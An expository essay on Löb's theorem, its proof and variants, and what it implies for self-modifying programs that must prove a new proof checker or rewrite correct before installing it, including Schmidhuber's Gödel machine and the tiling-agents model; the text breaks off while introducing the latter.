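# Löb's theorem and whether a self-improving system needs a fixed proof checker

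## What Löb's theorem says and how it is proved

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. A theory of ordinary strength can prove the sentence "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. The theorem is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and it matters to anyone designing a program that must have a proof before it changes itself.

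Suppose a program consists of a sorting routine, a scheduler, a compiler and a proof checker. It writes new versions of these parts and installs a new version only when it has a proof that the version does its job. The sorting routine's job is to output the same items as the input list, in increasing order, for every input list. The program finds a proof that a new routine does this, the checker verifies each line, and the program installs the routine. It replaces the scheduler and the compiler in the same way. The checker is now the slowest part, so the program writes a faster one. What should the program have to prove before it installs the new checker?

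Before a program replaces its proof checker, it is natural to require a proof, acceptable to the old checker, that every statement the new checker accepts as proved is true. If the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, only faster, then the old checker must accept a proof that every statement it accepts as proved is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof unless the underlying logic is inconsistent, though the program can still prove that the new checker meets some weaker requirements.

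### Theories, proofs and provability statements

A *theory*, called T from here on, is a formal language with axioms and rules, such that a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose sentences are about the natural numbers. Its symbols include 0, S for "the next number after", + and ×, and its axioms govern how these behave and allow proof by induction. The number 1 is written S0, and 2 is written SS0. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes two steps. The axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the axiom x + 0 = x turns that into SS0. A *proof checker* for PA confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The checker always finishes, but a search for a proof may run forever. T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ".

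PA's formulas refer only to numbers, so Gödel coded texts as numbers. Almost any reversible scheme will do. For example, if the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these codes as exponents of successive primes turns the sequence into one number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can also be coded as a number, and checking it becomes a calculation. Arithmetic can express that calculation by a formula Proof(p, x), which holds when p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* defines the provability predicate as "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". Replacing x with the code of φ gives the *provability statement* □φ, which expresses within T that T has a proof of φ.

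For example, PA proves □(1 + 1 = 2), because the two-step proof above has a code p, and PA can carry out the calculation which confirms that p passes. If PA is free of contradictions, then for each particular number p, it can also show by calculation that p does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof, which is the negation of □(0 = 1).

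T ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made outside T, while □φ is a sentence in T's language that T may or may not prove.

*Consistency* means that T proves no contradiction. In T's own language this is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory, such as PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, proves every sentence. *Soundness* is stronger and means that everything T proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. *Σ1-soundness* requires only that whenever T proves that a search succeeds after finitely many steps, it does. "There is an odd perfect number" is a claim of this kind, because checking the odd numbers in order would eventually find one if it existed. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, and Σ1-soundness implies consistency, but neither converse holds.

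A *reflection principle* is the set of all sentences □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ"), for every φ or for some stated class of φ. It is the closest one can come to stating T's soundness within T. The principle needs a separate sentence for each φ because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. For example, the instance for Goldbach's conjecture in PA is "if PA proves that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." Few mathematicians would hesitate to accept this sentence, but PA proves it only if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture itself.

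### The ingredients of the proof

The proof needs very little information about □. Three facts, the *derivability conditions*, are enough:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code, and T can do the calculation that verifies the proof, as in the example of 1 + 1 = 2. D2 holds because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ when χ is added as the last line, and T can prove that this works in general. D3 is D1 carried out inside T. T proves that if a proof of φ exists, the verification of that proof can itself be turned into a proof. D3 takes the most work to establish.

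D1 applies only when T proves φ, so it does not justify using φ → □φ inside T for every φ. This implication would mean that every true sentence has a proof in T, which is false for a theory like PA.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, used five conditions. He took four from the 1939 textbook of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and derived the fifth, D3 above, from the others. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), observe that D1 to D3 suffice for the proof. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) showed that neither Löb's set of conditions nor that of Hilbert and Bernays implies the other.

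The proof also uses the *fixed-point lemma*, also called the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ C(code of ψ). In other words, for any property of codes that T can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property.

The self-referential sentence Löb needed can be constructed as follows. Let B(k, n) be the function that takes the code k of a formula containing the variable a and returns the code of the sentence obtained by replacing a with the number n. Let k be the code of the formula "if the sentence with code B(a, a) is provable, then φ". Replacing a with k gives the sentence "if the sentence with code B(k, k) is provable, then φ". Since this sentence comes from replacing a with k in the formula with code k, its code is B(k, k) by the definition of B, so the sentence refers to its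 own code.

### The proof, line by line

**Theorem (Löb).** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

1. T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). *The fixed-point lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".*
2. T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ). *This is the left-to-right half of line 1.*
3. T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). *Line 2 has a proof, so by D1 T proves that it has one.*
4. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). *By D2: a proof of ψ, joined to the proof of line 2, would give a proof of "if ψ is provable, then φ".*
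5. T ⊢ □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). *D2 again: given a proof of that conditional, a proof of its "if" part would yield a proof of φ.*
6. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). *Lines 4 and 5, chained together.*
7. T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. *By D3: if ψ has a proof, then it is provable that ψ has a proof.*
8. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ. *Lines 6 and 7: any proof of ψ could be converted into a proof of φ.*
9. T ⊢ □φ → φ. *This is the hypothesis of the theorem, used here for the only time.*
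10. T ⊢ □ψ → φ. *Lines 8 and 9: if ψ is provable, then φ.*
11. T ⊢ ψ. *Line 10 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves the left-hand side too.*
12. T ⊢ □ψ. *T has just proved ψ, so by D1 it proves □ψ.*
13. T ⊢ φ. *Lines 10 and 12.* ∎

Lines 1 to 8 hold for any φ. Line 9 adds the assumption that □φ implies φ. This looks harmless, but combined with the self-referential sentence constructed for the proof, it lets us derive φ without any independent evidence for φ. The proof does not require T to be consistent or sound, and it does not depend on what φ is about.

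The converse is trivial. If T proves φ, then T proves ψ → φ for any sentence ψ, including □φ. So T proves the instance □φ → φ of the reflection principle exactly when it proves φ.

Löb pointed out, at the suggestion of the journal's referee, that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, and since B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B states. Therefore B is true, and hence A is true. Since A can be any sentence, every sentence is true. Unlike the liar paradox, this paradox does not use the word "not". In a formal theory, "provable" replaces "true", and the argument fails because the theory cannot in general prove "if A is provable, then A". Löb's theorem takes this step as an assumption. It states that if the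 theory proves "if A is provable, then A", then the theory proves A.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) uses 0 = S0, that is, 0 = 1. The instance of reflection is then □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves a contradiction. So a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

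Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the derivation gives some feel for why Löb's theorem is true. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T + ¬φ be T with ¬φ added as an axiom. Since T + ¬φ proves ¬φ, it also proves ¬□φ, the statement that T has no proof of φ. If T has no proof of φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction, and this implication is simple enough for T + ¬φ to prove. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

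In a 1933 note quoted by Halbach and Visser, Gödel remarked that no formal system containing arithmetic proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, and he gave the contradiction as an instance that cannot be proved. This left open whether T could prove the principle for every sentence that isn't absurd, or at least for some useful class, such as sentences of the form "this component meets its specification". Löb's theorem shows that T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

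The second theorem also supplies the promised example of a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound. Assume that PA is consistent. PA does not prove this, so the theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent. It proves that a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 succeeds, which is false. Because any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in the larger theory, the larger theory proves its own inconsistency, □⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. In general, a proof of □φ in T is reliable evidence that T proves φ only when T is Σ1-sound, so reviewers of a system that reasons about its own provability statements should want Σ1-soundness, not merely consistency.

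A designer cannot avoid Löb's theorem by moving to a somewhat weaker arithmetic. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, Visser (2026) gives his preferred form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, whose base is a theory that Samuel Buss designed for polynomial-time computation. No consistent theory with a checkable notion of proof can reproduce that base together with its own consistency statement. Work by Pavel Pudlák extends the result to Robinson's Q, which is too weak to prove that a + b = b + a, and Visser notes that the same line of proof also gives Löb's rule. Strengthening T does not help either. Set theory proves far more than PA, but Löb's theorem still applies to it, with set theory's own provability statement in place of PA's.

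T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. The formal version is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Together with D1, D2 and ordinary propositional logic, it forms the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA, meaning that GL yields every law of provability that can be written with □, "and", "or", "not" and "if" and that PA proves in all cases.

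### From Henkin's question to Löb's paper

Gödel's 1931 proof used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked, in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or independent of the theory. The answer is not obvious, because the sentence is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither case looks contradictory.

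Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula is used to express provability. He required only that T prove P(n) exactly when n codes a sentence that T proves. Henkin suggested simple examples that meet this condition. The resulting Henkin sentence is provable if P means "provable, or equal to t" for a suitable number t, and refutable if P means "provable, and different from t" for another suitable t. But in a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such formulas do not express provability, whichever numbers they are true of, and that the question about the straightforward formula was still open.

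The journal received Löb's paper in April 1954 and published it in June 1955. The Henkin sentence η satisfies η ↔ □η. The right-to-left direction is □η → η, so T proves η by Löb's theorem. Löb's first version covered only this sentence. The referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Albert Visser that he had been the referee.

Kreisel's formula with the refutable Henkin sentence is true of exactly the provable sentences, but Löb's theorem does not apply to it because it violates D2. So whether the theorem applies depends on how a formula expresses provability as well as on which sentences it is true of. The conditions also do not define provability. Halbach and Visser note that the formula x = x, which is true of everything, satisfies all of them.

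### Two misreadings

Löb's theorem concerns the absence of a certain proof in T. It does not mean, as some people think, that T is unsound or that nobody can know T is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes the same point about consistency: Gödel's result concerns derivability in the system itself, and mathematicians can show by a conclusive argument that many theories are consistent. For PA the argument is short. Every axiom is true of the natural numbers and every rule leads from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true. PA cannot reproduce this reasoning for all its sentences at once, because it has no formula for "true". Set theory can, so it proves □φ → φ for every φ when □ stands for provability in PA.

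A proof of PA's soundness in a much stronger theory will hardly reassure somebody who doubts PA, but a proof in PA itself would be no better. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own soundness would carry little weight even if it existed. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes PA as having "a problem of self-trust", a handy phrase but a little misleading, since a theory neither trusts nor distrusts anything. A designer who has good grounds to think T sound may go on thinking so, but she cannot turn those grounds into a T-proof of the general claim that T is sound, which is what a checker for T would need to accept it.

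The other misreading is that the theorem applies to any machine that reasons about itself. The proof needs D1, D2, D3 and a sentence like ψ, and it fails if any of them is missing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the theorem carries over to other readings of □, such as "the agent knows that", when those readings meet the conditions. S5, a standard logic of knowledge, satisfies D1 to D3 and has □φ → φ (what is known is true) as an axiom, yet it is consistent because its language has no way to build ψ. If sentences of that kind were added and the axiom kept, the thirteen lines above would prove every sentence.

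Testing fails a different condition, D2. Suppose a program accepts a claim about a new sorting routine once the claim has survived 10,000 random trials, and read □ as "has survived the trials". Let φ be "the routine sorts every list correctly" and χ be "the routine sorts the empty list correctly". The claim φ → χ is a truth of logic, so it survives any trial. φ may survive too, if none of the 10,000 lists is empty. But the routine may still crash when χ is tested directly. D2 is therefore false for this □, the derivation stops at line 4, and Löb's theorem does not apply to the program. However, the program has accepted φ, which is false.

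A real machine may well use different rules for replacing different parts, such as tests for the scheduler, proofs for the compiler, and an engineer's signature for the rest. Löb's theorem is then relevant only to the replacements governed by the rule "install this when the checker accepts a proof in T". In the four-part program at the start, that rule applied to every part, including the checker.

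## What a theory can still prove about its own proofs

Because of Löb's theorem, the four-part program has no T-proof that everything its new checker accepts is true. But T does prove many weaker statements about its own proofs, and a designer will want to know whether any of them is good enough. Some cover one proof at a time, some cover proofs up to a certain length, and some cover proofs that use only some of T's axioms. Other theories prove their own consistency outright, but they lack some ordinary arithmetic.

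### One proof at a time

For any particular number p and sentence φ, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the implication. If p does not, T can prove that by a finite check, and the implication follows because its "if" part is false. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this *explicit reflection*. He traces the idea to a 1938 lecture by Gödel and the proof to his own 1992 paper with Strassen.

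Explicit reflection does not give T general trust in its proofs. T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ" separately for each particular number p. But □φ means that *some* p codes a proof of φ, so □φ → φ is equivalent to the implication holding for every p, and T has a single proof of that only when it already proves φ. A consistent theory can even disprove a general statement while proving each instance of it. If PA is consistent, the theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" is an example, because it proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1 but also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code one.

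Explicit reflection lets the four-part program rely on φ after the new checker accepts a text p as a proof of φ and the old checker confirms that it is one. This is safe however bad the new checker is. But the old checker has to recheck every proof the program relies on, so the new checker's speed is useful only for rejecting bad candidates early.

### Proofs up to a fixed length

The notation □[n]φ means "φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols". For each fixed n, T proves □[n]φ → φ, because all texts of at most n symbols can be checked one by one. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none is, T proves that □[n]φ is false. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of up to 1,000 symbols, so this proof is far too long to write out.

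Much shorter proofs exist. Logicians have mostly studied the case where φ is a contradiction, and write Con(n) for "no T-proof of a contradiction has at most n symbols". Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reviews what is known about the length of T's shortest proof of Con(n). In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound of n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. Pudlák later proved an upper bound polynomial in n, for a class of theories that includes PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

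The upper bound comes from *partial truth definitions*. Although T cannot define truth for all its sentences, for any given level of complexity it has a formula that defines truth up to that level. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. So T can define truth for those formulas, prove that the axioms among them are true and that the rules preserve truth, and conclude that the last line is true and so is not 0 = 1. Since the argument works for any last line, it also proves □[n]φ → φ without the exhaustive search.

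The lower bound can be derived using a small program that searches all texts of up to n symbols for a T-proof that the program will print 0. It prints 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this kind. If the search succeeded, the program would print 1 and T could verify this by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the program prints 0, and every T-proof of this fact has more than n symbols. This reasoning can also be carried out in T. From Con(m), where m is a suitable power of n, T proves in relatively few additional symbols that the program prints 0. Any T-proof of Con(m) must therefore have nearly n symbols, where n is a small power of m.

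Friedman's bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved "for every n, Con(n)", it could prove any particular Con(n) by substituting n. Writing n in binary takes only about log n symbols, so for large n this proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

A length limit requires the designer to fix n in advance, and the proof of consistency up to n gets longer as n grows. If that proof had n² symbols, a limit of a billion symbols would require a proof of 10¹⁸ symbols. For some finitely axiomatized theories with a convenient proof format, Pudlák lowered the upper bound on the proof's length to a constant multiple of n. But Duclaux and colleagues, whose system is PA with one extra axiom and its mirror image, say it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough for that system. A checker that accepts only proofs of up to n symbols may therefore be unable to accept the proof of its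 own consistency up to n.

Somebody who doubts PA would rather see Con(n) for PA proved in a weaker theory. Chow (2018) reports in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that Pudlák and others expect the length of such proofs to grow faster than any polynomial in n. If they are right, any proof short enough to read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

### One proof for all lengths

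Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the obstacle returns if we avoid choosing n by proving the claim once, with the length limit as a variable. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows fast enough with k.

**Theorem (Critch).** If T ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k), then for some number K, T ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

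For example, let p(k) be "version k of the scheduler meets its specification", and let f(k) = k. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Then T proves that every version after some point meets its specification, even if nobody has examined them. If infinitely many versions are faulty, T has proved something false. If the claim is a sentence φ that does not mention k, "for all k, if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, and the theorem reduces to Löb's.

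Critch's proof follows the thirteen lines of the standard one while keeping count of symbols. The self-referential sentence becomes a formula ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but well below f. The derivability conditions acquire lengths:

- **D1.** One fixed proof of a statement about all k yields a proof for any particular k at a cost of about log k symbols, mostly for writing k down.
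- **D2.** A proof of φ → χ with a symbols and a proof of φ with b symbols give a proof of χ with a + b symbols plus a constant.
- **D3.** If φ has a proof of at most a symbols, then T can prove that it has one, using at most E(a) symbols.

For large k, the total stays below f(k), so the hypothesis applies at the same point as in the original proof, and p(k) follows. This works whenever f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

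Critch uses the theorem to show that certain programs cooperate. Two copies of a program read each other's source code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. The copies cooperate once k is large, even though each seems to have to wait for the other, which would make both searches fail. T proves, for all k at once, that if there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, then they cooperate. By the theorem, it follows that they do cooperate for large k. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

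Critch argued that E should be roughly linear for practical theorem provers, and a 2022 paper he wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that, in their own system, E is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies D3 only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. Duclaux and colleagues verified the result in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the code, and the step corresponding to D3 took 96,000 of about 159,000 lines.

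A degree of 16 is still very large. Even with every constant set to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ exceeds k for all k from 3 to about 3 × 10³², so this bound does not show that the obstacle arises at lengths a real checker could handle. The obstacle probably arises much sooner, since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree, but a designer who relies on small limits has no proof either way.

### Finite parts of Peano arithmetic

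PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction contributes a separate axiom for each formula, but any one proof uses only finitely many. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, a property known as *reflexivity*.

The argument again uses partial truth definitions. Cut elimination rewrites any proof of a contradiction from a finite set of axioms so that it contains no formula more complex than the most complex axiom. PA can define truth for formulas up to that complexity and prove that no such proof ends in 0 = 1. For each finite set W of its axioms and each φ, PA also proves that if W proves φ, then φ. Unlike the results above, this covers proofs of every length with a single argument. If the new checker accepts only proofs from a fixed finite list of PA's axioms, then for any given claim, the old checker can accept, before the replacement,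 a proof that the claim is true if the new checker accepts a proof of it.

However, the new checker accepts fewer theorems than the old one. If W contains enough basic arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, it does not prove its own consistency, so the next replacement on the same terms needs an even weaker set. PA also cannot prove the single sentence stating that all its finite parts are consistent. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so that sentence would amount to the consistency of PA. This approach doesn't help a theory with finitely many axioms, because such a theory is one of its own finite parts.

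### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Gödel's second theorem holds even for Robinson's Q, but Q proves that any two numbers have a product. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that do not prove this, and some of them prove their own consistency.

These theories treat multiplication as a relation, and they can confirm that 6 × 7 = 42, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. In logicians' terms, they do not prove that multiplication is *total*. Proofs about proofs need long texts, and long texts have enormous codes. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, while multiplying it by itself roughly doubles its number of digits. Because these theories guarantee only addition, they cannot show that the texts needed for a step like D3 always exist.

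The consistency statement is easy to prove because Willard includes it as an axiom about the whole theory, including that axiom. The hard part is showing from outside the theory that it is consistent. For the theories discussed here, the statement concerns proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that breaks the negation of a claim into cases until every case contradicts itself, without allowing intermediate lemmas in the usual way. Willard's survey *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that the self-consistency results for tableaux fail if the theory also assumes that multiplication is total.

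A theory like this is of little use for checking software. It cannot prove that a routine for squaring numbers returns an answer for every input. When texts are coded compactly as numbers, doubling a text's length roughly squares its code, so the theory also cannot prove that every text has another twice its length. It therefore could not verify that a compiler whose output may be twice as long as its input always produces an output.

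### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that PA proves its own consistency. According to his paper *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Hilbert understood consistency as an infinite series of statements of the form "D is free of contradictions", one for each derivation D. In PA the series is "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these statements by calculation.

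Artemov adds a uniform method he calls a *selector proof*. It consists of a computable function s and a single PA-proof that, for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Given a derivation, s finds a bound on the complexity of its formulas, then uses the partial truth definition for that level to write a proof that every line is true and therefore that none of them is 0 = 1.

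Artemov's result is that PA proves "for every x, PA *proves* that x is not a proof of a contradiction". The obvious objection is that this differs from Gödel's consistency sentence, "for every x, x is not a proof of a contradiction". Getting from the first to the second takes a reflection principle that PA lacks. PA's reflexivity would supply one if s(x), the proof PA gives for each x, always used axioms from a single finite set, but more complex derivations x need more axioms.

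Artemov replies that it is Gödel's sentence that fails to express consistency accurately. Some models of PA contain "nonstandard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in those models "for every x" covers these numbers too, although they cannot code any real derivation. So in his view, the sentence PA fails to prove is stronger than consistency. Both sides agree on what PA proves and disagree only about which statement should be called consistency.

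There is also a much simpler selector. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If x does, it uses the contradiction to prove that x codes no such proof. PA proves that this selector always works, but that is no evidence about whether PA is consistent. Artemov rules it out by requiring that a selector come from a meaningful informal proof, and he points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on a judgement about which formula expresses consistency. That is a fair reply to a logician, but it is less helpful to the designer of a proof checker because both selectors pass the same formal test.

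Kurahashi and Sinclaire observed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that includes PA plus Gödel's consistency sentence for PA. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this a "firm upper limit" on Artemov's program, but also shows that PA has selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many theories somewhat stronger than PA.

Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, but explicit reflection already shows that there is no such barrier to checking derivations one at a time. The four-part program needs a general statement about all proofs. PA proves that each instance of "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ" has a PA-proof, but a program that then treated the general statement as proved would be using a rule that PA does not have. Artemov does not add this rule, which would let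 PA prove Gödel's consistency sentence and so make it a stronger theory.

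## Where a rule for replacing components needs self-trust

Whether the weaker statements that T proves about its own proofs are enough for the four-part program depends on what its replacement rule requires. The rule "Install this when the checker accepts a proof in T" doesn't specify what the proof must establish. Two published designs, from 2003 and 2013, do specify this, and each contains a line that requires a T-proof of □φ → φ.

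### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Its initial software, p, has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and could be any existing learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which keeps producing candidate rewrites, each called *switchprog* and paired with a proof about it.

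The machine runs in discrete steps. At step t, s(t) is the entire content of its memory, Env(t) is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward it receives. If N is the last step of the machine's life, the utility of being in a given state at step t is the reward it can expect from then on:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(N) | s, Env ]

The design also allows other goals, such as the worst-case reward, as long as a formula can express them.

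The machine runs a switchprog only if the proof that comes with it ends in a *target theorem*. In words, the target theorem states that running this switchprog at time t₁ has higher utility than leaving p as it is and searching on. In symbols:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

Here switchbit is a single bit of memory, and setting it to 1 means handing control to the switchprog. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) stands for the state at t₁ with that bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because recognizing the theorem and making the switch take time. When the machine finds a target theorem, it tests whether it can still act before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and runs the switchprog, which may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

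The right-hand side is the utility of continuing to search, which includes the benefit of any better rewrite that the unchanged searcher would find later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting as well as better than the current software. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites that pass this test globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial searcher.

A theory that proves such inequalities has to describe the machine itself, so the initial axioms must cover a good deal:

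- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next. One of Schmidhuber's examples states that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless there is a jump.
- **Rewards:** what each input is worth and what each computation or action costs. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits reads 11.
- **Environment:** whatever the designer knows about how inputs depend on earlier outputs. This may be as little as "the inputs follow some computable probability distribution".
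- **Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.**
- **Initial state:** the content of the memory at step 1, which includes p.
- **Goal:** the formula for u.

The axioms about the initial state can describe p in full even though p contains them, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

The design has no separate proof checker. The searcher can lengthen a proof only with a few built-in instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule to earlier lines, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory, so every proof is valid as it is written. These instructions are part of p, so a rewrite can replace them too, which Schmidhuber considers the main advantage of the design. Marcus Hutter's earlier general problem solvers used a proof searcher that nothing could modify, so they could not remove constant slowdowns, which Schmidhuber says are typically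 far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can remove any slowdown that it can prove is worth removing.

### The missing step in the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber gives the example of a switchprog that makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast and changes nothing else, an improvement that may be easy to prove. The natural argument is that the faster searcher will find the same rewrites sooner, and that finding them sooner is better.

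But installing rewrites sooner is better only if the rewrites are good. If the searcher is going to install a rewrite that ruins the machine, doubling its speed just ruins the machine sooner. Let T be the theory given by the machine's axioms and rules. By analyzing p, T can prove that the machine installs a later rewrite only after proving a target theorem φ about that rewrite, and so only if □φ. To conclude that the later rewrite is an improvement, T has to infer φ from □φ.

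Nobody can say in advance which target theorems the searcher will reach, so the argument needs □φ → φ for all of them. By Löb's theorem, T can prove all these implications only if it proves every target theorem, including those about rewrites that erase the memory and yield no reward. Since T can presumably refute some of those, it would then be inconsistent.

Some target theorems don't need this step. If a rewrite leaves all later rewrites and their timing unchanged, the later rewrites contribute equally to both sides of the inequality and cancel. The step is also unnecessary if the rewrite deletes the proof searcher. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever forever, and notes that a Gödel machine there may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. That rewrite ends self-improvement, but it is among the easiest to justify, because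 T can prove how much reward constant lever-pressing yields, and that no policy yields more, without assuming anything about later proofs.

A machine that will run for a known number of steps, N, might avoid the problem in another way, because it can only find proofs short enough to write down in N steps. T does prove □[n]φ → φ for a fixed length limit n. But the known proofs of such statements get longer as n grows, and the machine might stop before it can write out the one it needs.

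Schmidhuber asks what prevents later changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes that depend on it, so all "meta-levels" collapse into one. This correctly describes what a target theorem states, but it does not show that T can prove a target theorem whose truth depends on later proofs being right.

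He acknowledges that the machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove, but adds that if there is no proof then "humans cannot do much either". But a designer with good grounds for thinking T sound can see that the faster searcher is an improvement, even though there may be no proof of this in T.

His optimality theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but its proof moves from "T proves that switching now is better" to "switching now is better", which requires that what T proves about utility be true. In an example of Schmidhuber's, the machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. Suppose an axiom wrongly gives the closing time as 9:00. The axioms may still be consistent, but the machine could now prove that it is better to finish a calculation first and leave at 8:40. It would rewrite itself to do that, and the agent would go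 hungry.

### A parent and its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated the missing step in a much simpler model. The model has no rewards or probabilities, only an agent that acts when it has a proof. A design *tiles* if an agent of that design will approve building another agent like itself.

Suppose an agent, the parent, looks after an archive of lists. Its goal G is that at midnight the archive is either fully sorted or exactly as it was that morning. G includes the second option because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also accept acts that change nothing important, so that an agent without a proof can safely do nothing. The parent carries out an act only after its checker accepts a T-proof that the act leads to G.

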